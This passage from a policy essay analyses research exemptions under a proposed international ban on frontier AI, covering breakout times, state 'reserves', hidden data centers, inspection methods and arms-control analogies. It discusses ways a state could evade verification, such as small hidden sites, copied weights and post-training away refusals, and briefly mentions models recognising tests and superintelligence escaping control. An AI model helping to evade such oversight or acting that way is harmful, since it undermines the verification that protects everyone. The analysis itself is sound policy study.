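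The 290 days would also shrink as researchers found ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a factor of three each year, the time after *n* years is 290 ÷ 3ⁿ days. But this rate comes from a 2024 study of past progress and may now be too low. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' worth of gains, or a factor of nine.

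| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 days | 290 days | 290 days | 290 days |
| 3 times | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 9 times | 290 days | 32 days | 4 days | 10 hours |

The last row is more speculative than the others. METR's estimate is for capabilities in general, which also improve when a company buys more chips, but the row is calculated as if the whole speed-up came from better methods. METR's range is also wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. After one year, the run would take 69 days at the low end of that range and 11 days at the high end.

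A ban that stopped research on better methods would keep the state in the first row. The breakout time for a new model therefore depends on both the limits on training and how well the restrictions on research work. If a state let its exempt laboratory look for more efficient methods and kept the results secret, its breakout time would fall while its rivals still assumed the longer one. Post-training a strong existing model is so quick that better methods would hardly shorten it.

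### What would already exist when a ban began

These figures assume that the state has a model worth post-training. Several states already have one. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic reports that its models' time horizon on software tasks was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. METR then found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure. Time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

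If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow eightfold during a year of treaty negotiations, from 16 hours to 128, or just over three working weeks. Each month of negotiation would therefore add to the capability that every signatory with a leading AI company could keep.

A long time horizon does not make a model a good independent researcher. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for many purposes, but when a state can check the answer, it could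 run an agent several times and keep the best result.

Much AI research consists of tasks whose answers can be checked, and models already do a large share of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of the measured work without human involvement.

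The 26 percent is the company's estimate of its own work, made with help from its own models. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. An AI might rate its own contribution too generously. But the increase since February is large, and METR's outside assessment is consistent with it. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

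### Research that the models do themselves

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting training, as their draft mainly does, is not enough once a model can substantially automate AI development. Anthropic's figures suggest that models that at least partly meet this description would already exist if a ban were adopted at the end of 2026. An exempt laboratory could use them without starting a restricted training run.

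An Anthropic experiment published in April 2026 shows what such a laboratory might legitimately do. A group of Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments, shared their findings and closed 97 percent. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, less than the price of one H100 chip.

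People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. Even so, Anthropic says people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. The same agents could have worked on a method for training stronger agents if someone had given them that goal and a way to score it. The software, the models and most of the daily work would have been the same.

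Another Anthropic test is closer to prohibited research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, the best Claude model made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

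A state could not expect to divide the 290 days by 52, because the test starts with code that leaves a lot of room for improvement. In the breakout arithmetic, the chips already run at 40 percent of their rated speed. Perfect code could raise this to 100 percent at most, and the run would still take about 116 days. To shorten it further, the agents would have to find methods that need fewer operations or make each operation faster. This is harder than speeding up code, though both involve running many experiments and measuring the results.

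The state could put a very large number of agents to work on the problem. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. With 100 billion weights in use and 10 percent utilization, 10,000 chips could write about 5 million tokens per second, enough to run 100,000 agents at once if each wrote 50 tokens per second. The agents' experiments would also need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed number would have to divide them between running agents and running experiments.

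It's not clear how much so many agents could achieve with so few chips for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling of progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing would hold AI researchers back. He still finds it plausible that computing will become the limit a little later, and that some new methods work only at larger scales. Anthropic is also a poor model for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, because Epoch AI reports that its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold each year. A limit on chips would probably slow AI-run research, but there is little evidence yet that it would stop it.

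### Why a state would want a reserve

The most obvious reason to keep a reserve is fear that someone else will cheat. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A state with a short breakout time could wait longer before choosing. A state that had dismantled everything might have to decide early, on weak evidence, or lose the option to build it.

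Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of how such fear can outweigh caution. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would kill everyone. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival, and considers these outcomes equally bad, would go ahead. It would hold back if it thought China's chance was below 10 percent.

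They nevertheless oppose a race, because the assumptions that make superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous to its owner. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too if it escaped control. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one state's loss of control would endanger all the others.

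Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to keep a ban if the other keeps it and to break it if the other breaks it. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The first and last rows below use Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs for one state. The middle row adds a reserve, assuming it lowers the state's payoff by one point if the rival is honest and raises it by one point if the rival cheats.

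| | Rival keeps the ban | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban, no reserve | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the ban, hold a reserve | 9 | 1 |
| Break the ban | 2 | 1 |

(In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, their printed table has the outcomes in which only one side cheats the wrong way round. The figures here follow their text.)

Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps the ban. Keeping it without a reserve is worth 10*p* on average, and breaking it is worth *p* + 1. If these were the only choices, the state would keep the ban whenever it thought *p* was above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Keeping the ban with a reserve is worth 8*p* + 1, which is better than breaking it at any *p* above zero and better than keeping it without a reserve when *p* is below 50 percent. If the reserve lowered the state's payoff by only a tenth of a point when the rival kept the ban, the state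 would want one unless it was more than 91 percent sure that the rival would keep it.

A government can therefore want the ban to succeed and still want a reserve, especially if the reserve costs little. A research exemption keeps the cost low, since the state would be paying for the chips and researchers anyway. The reserve even helps in one respect, by giving a nervous government an alternative to breaking the ban.

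But this calculation holds the rival's honesty fixed. If the rival sees the reserve, it may become more suspicious, build its own and be quicker to abandon the ban in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, through anything from hacking to attacks on data centers. A reserve that could become a powerful agent within days would be an obvious target, because the rival could not safely wait for proof. The downside of a reserve could then be much larger than one point.

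*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how much a state would lose by falling behind. James Fearon argues that AI of general human ability would not let anyone safely attack a nuclear-armed country, since no attacker could be sure of destroying all its weapons or stopping those that remained. If he is right, the United States and China need a reserve less than they may think. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and that fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead them to strike even if the breakthrough was impossible. The same fear could lead them to keep a reserve.

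Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to such AI. She recommends faster and more open development, which a ban would rule out. But her worry applies to a ban with broad research exemptions, because they could keep states uncertain about their rivals for as long as the ban lasted.

The danger to the owner is a better argument against using a reserve to build superintelligence than against keeping the reserve. Present agents are much less dangerous than superintelligence, and a government could reasonably believe that it could control thousands of them for hacking or weapons research. It might also expect to stop in time if it began to build something stronger. Katzke and Futerman's argument should therefore discourage well-informed leaders from building superintelligence, but it gives them less reason to avoid the steps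 that lead up to it.

A reserve can also lose value with age, and like the Soviet Union's standby germ plants, it is useful only if it still works when the order comes. India's nuclear option lasted well because a bomb design that worked in 1974 would still work years later. AI goes out of date much faster. Epoch AI finds that the available capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If that continued, chips that a state locked away today would have about a twentieth of their present share of that capacity after two years. Researchers who stopped working would lose touch with the subject, and stored agents would fall behind those of a rival that had secretly continued its research.

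A successful ban would slow this decline, since nobody else would be making progress. Stored weights do not wear out, and businesses would keep replacing their chips for lawful uses. The staff's skills, the unpublished methods and the state's ability to catch up with a cheater would deteriorate most. An active safety program would keep the staff in practice and the methods current. A government that wanted a useful reserve would therefore press for permission to continue research, because it would gain much less from permission only to store what it already had.

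## Whether other states would notice

A government could misuse an exempt AI laboratory by passing its models to a hidden site or by doing forbidden work there. It could also build up a reserve while obeying every rule. How much other governments would notice depends largely on scale. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025), the draft treaty's lead author, compares the power draw of one H100 chip to that of an average home. A site with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much electricity as a town. But a small experiment may need only one server, and copied weights fit on a few disks.

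### A hidden site

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The table combines the paper's findings with the breakout arithmetic, again assuming that chips do useful work at 40 percent of their rated speed and that the model fits in their memory.

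| H100 chips | Power | What shows outside | Post-training, 10²³ operations | New model, 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 1 month | 79 years |

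A site small enough to escape notice could not train a new frontier model, but it could turn an existing model into a better agent. Other states would therefore miss the quickest way to violate the ban if they relied on spotting large sites.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes largely from one researcher's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would help less with small sites, because the world has somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers that draw more than 0.1 megawatt. A test that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of them would produce 100 to 300 false alarms.

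These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find underwater or otherwise concealed data centers whose staff kept good security. Allowing for concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They get a rough upper limit by counting chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as a state would need for the 7-hour run in the table.

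Finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was likely to find something. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret site. If its search would find such a site nine times out of ten but finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If the search would succeed only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. On the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example, neither chance would justify breaking the ban, but 18 percent would be enough to make a cheap reserve worth having.

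Chips are easier for inspectors to track than germs, because a laboratory can grow more germs but can't make more chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. This would work much better for new chips than for the millions already sold. A state that wanted a hidden site would try to set chips aside before the count began.

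### What a small laboratory could discover

A hidden laboratory might want to find better methods as well as run existing models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop 36 training improvements that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He added up the computing used for the experiments in the papers that introduced those improvements.

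About half of the improvements needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. Researchers developed the transformer on a machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone own sixteen H100s without monitoring, so a state could do much of this research without having to hide its chips.

Barnett's figures could be too low, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, or too high, because the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to limit their use. The computing required is also rising, and if the trend continued to 2028, a typical improvement would need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett did not study post-training methods, which matter most for agents and have usually needed less computing.

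A more basic limitation of small experiments is that some improvements pay off fully only in large models. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested many of these improvements on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Even after adding estimates for others, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A small secret laboratory would have seen that the transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow with scale.

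A hidden laboratory would want to test its best ideas on more chips than it has. The exempt laboratory is an obvious place to do this, because it has the chips and a lawful reason to train models. Inspectors there might notice an unpublished method, and noticing one may be the best chance of discovering the hidden laboratory.

### Forbidden work inside a declared laboratory

A safety laboratory and a weapons laboratory could look identical from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellites can show construction, cooling equipment and backup generators, but not the chips inside. Even complete knowledge of the building would not reveal what people do there. Epoch AI, which maps such sites, says that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave Epoch "in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's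 *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives the fullest account of what else a government could do. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and independent researchers with few resources. He describes 28 methods of catching or preventing violations, in four groups. The last column below is a judgment about how well each group of methods would work against a government that controls the laboratory and wants to cheat.

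| Target | Methods | Examples | Against an uncooperative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, searches | Whistleblowers and spying can work; interviews and searches need permission |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, record-keeping | Work only if the state shows inspectors the real code and records |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training runs and on what models write | Miss any chips the state has not declared |
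| Spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from spreading | Little use once the state has such a model |

Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not really verification. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective methods against secret projects, and automated checks the best for declared organizations. In his earlier talk, he called verifying a research ban "pretty hard" and one of the weak points of the plan.

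An exempt state laboratory does not fit neatly into any of Scher's three categories. Inspectors know where it is, as they would with a company, but it has the secrecy and resources of a covert government project. Most methods for declared organizations assume managers will largely cooperate and fear the law. Scher would have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, but he expects this to fail against a highly competent violator. In a state laboratory, the government could order the employees to sign.

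Automated code review is more promising. An AI could read every file and experiment log and report only violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the rest. But inspectors would have to confirm that the chips ran the same code the AI had reviewed. The review would also be better at spotting an unfamiliar method than at judging purpose. If researchers are allowed to train agents for studies of misbehavior, code that makes an agent more capable could look legitimate.

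Inspectors could also test the laboratory's models for gains in ability that its declared work does not explain. They would need to be sure the laboratory had given them its best model. Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested, so Scher treats the results as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Copied weights would be even harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors can measure a plant's plutonium and ask about any that is missing. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so a later inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors would have to catch the transfer, which takes minutes, or find the copy in use elsewhere.

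Physical access can make up for some of this. Inspectors who live at a site, count its chips and watch its cables can learn a good deal without any new technology, which is why Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification. They add that it would need substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection. A right to inspect can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

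### A reserve that breaks no rule

When a state builds up only what its exemption allows, there is no violation for whistleblowers to report or code reviewers to find. Other governments would learn more by estimating the state's breakout time, or how long it would need to build a prohibited system. Inspectors could count its chips, test its models and find out roughly how many people can train an agent. They could not easily assess its unpublished methods, which may exist only in private notes and people's memories.

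Even a good estimate might not lead other governments to act. They are used to arguing about whether a rival has cheated. A report that a rival had obeyed the rules but could break out of the ban within a week would give them no agreed reason to impose sanctions.

### Is AI more like missiles or germs?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian AI look alike and AI is likely to spread through armies and economies. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

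Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and to be separate from the ordinary economy. A state could also keep its training chips separate from the chips that run military systems, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other. They add that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could weaken this argument.

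These conclusions are compatible because they concern different activities. A large training run is easy to distinguish by its size. Work on agents in an exempt laboratory is hard to distinguish on almost every part of Vaynman and Volpe's test, because it uses the same chips and largely the same methods as lawful work, and switching from lawful to forbidden work could take only days. Only deployment might be easier to distinguish, since a forbidden agent that a state used outside the laboratory could leave traces in the systems it touched.

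*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares producing nuclear material with turning it into a weapon. Production needs a few large, slow plants that are hard to disguise. Making the weapon takes a small workshop, which could be on any of many military bases. Training a frontier model is similar to producing the material, and post-training is similar to making the weapon. A ban that leaves existing models in use therefore lets states keep the product of the step that is easiest to monitor.

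### Why inspection can threaten the inspected

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit weapons when both sides would save money. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires the inspected state to reveal more than it safely can.

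Their model also shows why a short breakout time makes inspection more difficult. In a simplified version that treats future gains as equal to present ones, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for compliance, which a cheater loses once others find out. *G* is what the state gains by having the weapon instead of being caught without it, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

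Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need to catch 22 percent of the unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, they need to catch about 63 percent. A state that uses its exemption to get closer to the banned capability therefore has to accept more intrusive inspection to reassure its rivals.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government with an honest AI safety laboratory might likewise refuse inspection, for example because its intelligence agencies used the same chips.

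The trade-off also appeared in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War, not only in the case of Iraq. But the model assumes that monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. That assumption fits battleships better than research, where a seemingly reliable sign of cheating can flag mostly innocent cases. False alarms would make an agreement harder to keep than the formula suggests.

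In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring can make agreement less likely. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each side might ask for the other's chip counts, network traffic and records of use. It could also use these to work out how fast its rival can mobilize computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI would extract more from the same records, including those a government had stored for years.

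The inspected state would therefore hand over less. Its rival would be less certain, opponents of the treaty at home would demand stronger proof, and negotiators would have to ask for more access, which would revive the fear of spying. Daley's example is the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

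No AI agreement exists yet to test this argument. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better monitoring from outside a country makes agreement easier because it requires no access. Daley's warning is strongest for records from inside a laboratory, which monitors would need to check an exempt program. As a remedy, he proposes "filterability", meaning that monitors should be able to confirm compliance without receiving any other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they received. He doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile government.

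James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, considers calls for international AI agreements premature and would rather amend existing treaties. He argues that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia do not share a fear like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created, and that nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that will last. He also says verification is difficult. The United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan by mistake, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link it to weapons. Lewis was writing mainly about AI and biological weapons.

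His point about limits applies to the draft treaties too, since better methods would keep reducing how much training a dangerous model needs. But even if it is too early to sign an agreement, it may not be too early to prepare for one. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Political conditions can also change faster than that. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or domestic unrest can lead rivals to accept intensive verification.

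### Whether anyone would talk

Defectors and exiles have often revealed what inspectors and satellites missed. Pasechnik's defection persuaded Western leaders to act on Biopreparat. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States learned about most of Iraq's biological program only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exile opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors, who were much better at confirming a violation once somebody had told them where to look, then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

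A secret AI research program might have far fewer people who could reveal it. Scher observes that such research now needs both experts and chips, but may need only chips and a capable model once AI can do the research itself. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, AI agents already did most of the daily work.

Biopreparat had about 9,000 key scientists and engineers, and Pasechnik defected about 16 years after it was founded. That is one major defection in roughly 144,000 person-years, or somewhat fewer if the staff grew over time. As a crude estimate, a team of 50 with the same defection rate would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a major defection in any year.

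AI researchers in an open country would probably be much more willing to talk than Soviet scientists, who could rarely travel and were watched by the KGB. If they were a hundred times more likely to talk, the team of 50 would have about a 30 percent chance of exposure over ten years, while a team of 1,000 would have about a 50 percent chance each year. One defection is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but team size makes a large difference whatever the true rate is.

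Rewards could make whistleblowing more likely. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and payments like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. A state could respond by choosing loyal staff and keeping their families in the country, which is easier with 50 people than with thousands.

AI agents might themselves become informants. Scher and Thiergart discuss training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, and developers could presumably train them to report violations too. But a state with the model weights could remove this behavior through post-training, much as it could remove refusals.

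The people who remained might not know enough to expose anything. At Vector, the Soviet virus institute, very few staff officially knew that the program was offensive. An engineer in an exempt AI laboratory might spend months making an agent better at breaking into computers, believing the purpose was to test defenses. If she defected, she could describe the work accurately, and her government could reply that the treaty allowed it.

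## Ways to limit a research exemption

Anyone accused of violating a treaty has a strong defense if the treaty permits safety research in general terms. Drafters can weaken that defense by limiting how much of the banned thing a laboratory may have, and where. They can also require a project's design to fit its stated aim, move the work to a shared facility, give foreign governments a say before it starts, or set an end date for the permission. Governments have tried versions of most of these limits in regulating nerve agents, whaling and nuclear explosives. The remaining option is to allow no exemption.

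### Caps on quantity and place

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the quantities allowed under its exemption. The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1, which lists the most toxic chemicals that states have developed as weapons and the ingredients for the last step in making them. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a member state may have these chemicals only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection. It may hold at most one tonne in total and acquire at most one tonne a year. It must also be able to justify the amount, so a country that needs 50 grams to test gas masks may not keep a tonne.

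The one-tonne cap can stop a country from equipping an army, but it does little to prevent assassinations. A tonne is tiny beside the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that eight states declared between them (OPCW, 2025). But about 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill a person, so a tonne is, in theory, 100 million lethal doses.

The convention also limits where members may make the chemicals.

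| Site | Purpose | Yearly limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Any permitted purpose | The national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further site per country | Protection | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved sites | Research, medicine, drug-making | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medicine, drug-making | Under 100 g each | No |

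At the main facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 liters may not exceed 500 liters. Engineers may not set up production lines to run continuously. These rules limit how much a member could produce as well as how much it stocks, because a member that wanted an arsenal would first have to build a bigger plant. The Soviet Union's standby germ factories would have broken a similar size limit even while they stood empty.

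Protective work gets stricter treatment than medical research. A university may make a few grams of a nerve agent for a medical study without telling the inspectors, but a country that makes any amount to test protective equipment must do so at one of two declared sites. The tightest rules therefore apply to the activity that offers a military the best cover for a weapons program. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes military AI altogether.

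A member must give the OPCW the location of a new site, an inventory of its equipment and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before work begins. Every year the member reports what the site made and what it plans to make next. Inspectors also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose, except at the main facility. At the end of 2024, 24 countries had a total of 28 declared sites. The OPCW inspected 11 of them that year and spent an average of 21 inspector-days on each. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records an inspection of Britain's main facility, at the Porton Down defense laboratory.

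The best-known cases of suspected evasion did not involve these declared sites. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons program. It later amended its declaration 20 times to correct omissions, including a production plant, four research and development sites and work on six agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues about the declaration and considered only seven resolved.

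The one-tonne limit applies only to chemicals on Schedule 1, which did not change from 1997 until June 2020. Until then, the list omitted the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed under a program called Foliant. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* dates the first publication of their structures to a 2009 book by Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on Soviet chemical weapons. Before the 2020 change, a laboratory could make Novichok agents without counting them toward the limit. Making them as weapons was still illegal because the convention also has a purpose test, but inspectors had no routine way to check.

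In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. A second incident that June killed one person. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that Britain accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons development dating from the 1970s. Russia denied any involvement and told Britain to use the formal clarification procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but Britain did not. In November 2019, the convention's members agreed to add several families of Novichok agents to its Annex on Chemicals.

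Two months after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was still not on any list. Its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Costanzi Research's *Amendment to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* recommends adding another family of chemicals that Mirzayanov described and the amendment missed. The poisonings show that a one-tonne cap is irrelevant to someone who needs only a few milligrams, and that a chemist can design an agent the list does not cover. They do not prove that anyone misused a declared protective laboratory. The OPCW's analysis of the Salisbury samples confirmed which chemical the British had found, but it did not establish who had made it.

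### A cap for an AI laboratory

Capping the number of agents would achieve little, because a laboratory can copy them. A cap on chips at one named site would be closer to the limit on reaction vessels. If each country were allowed 100 H100s at its exempt laboratory, the laboratory could run about 1,000 agents at once, on the assumptions used earlier for larger sites. That is enough for many studies of how agents misbehave. Post-training with 10²³ operations would take those chips a month, and training with 10²⁴ operations would take most of a year.

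A month gives inspectors at the site a fair chance to notice a forbidden run. The cap would mainly hurt research on how a model's behavior changes as it grows, since the laboratory could not train large models itself. It would fail if the government copied the weights to a commercial data center with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips in the building and control what leaves it.

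New training methods could get around a cap on AI much as the Novichok agents got around Schedule 1. The draft by Scher and colleagues would help prevent this with a list of approved training methods, because a method not yet invented would stay forbidden until officials added it to the list. A chemical treaty written this way would have covered the Novichok agents from the start, but chemists would have needed permission for every new pesticide. AI safety researchers would likewise depend on officials to update the list quickly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning to bring their amended list into force.

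### Judging a program by its design

In its 2014 whaling ruling, the International Court of Justice judged JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic program, by how well its design fitted its stated aims. The court set no limit on how many whales a country may kill for science, and it declined to rule on the program's scientific merit or on Japan's motives.

Under JARPA II, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan had killed about 400 minke whales a year under an earlier program with similar aims, and it launched JARPA II before outside scientists had finished reviewing the earlier results. In the first seven seasons of JARPA II, Japan killed a total of 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13.

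Japan blamed the shortfall partly on protesters who obstructed its ships. But it kept the same aims and targets and argued that smaller samples could still give useful results. The judges concluded that the targets had probably been larger than the science required. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the program but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers with results from it, and these used data from nine animals.

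The whaling convention allows a country to sell the meat of whales that it kills for research, so the sales alone did not count against Japan. But the judges held that a country may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research needs. A similar rule would be useful for AI. A company could sell what it learned from an exempt project, but it could not train a larger agent than the study required just so that the agent would also make a good product.

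Japan canceled its Antarctic hunt for the following season. In late 2015 it began a new twelve-year program with a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60 percent fewer than before. An expert panel had already found that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales. Japan also told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction in disputes over living marine resources. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

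The ruling therefore saved many whales, but it could not keep Japan in the treaty. Japan also learned from the ruling how to write a plan that looked more reasonable, but it could do so only by cutting the catch, so this is less of a defect than it seems.

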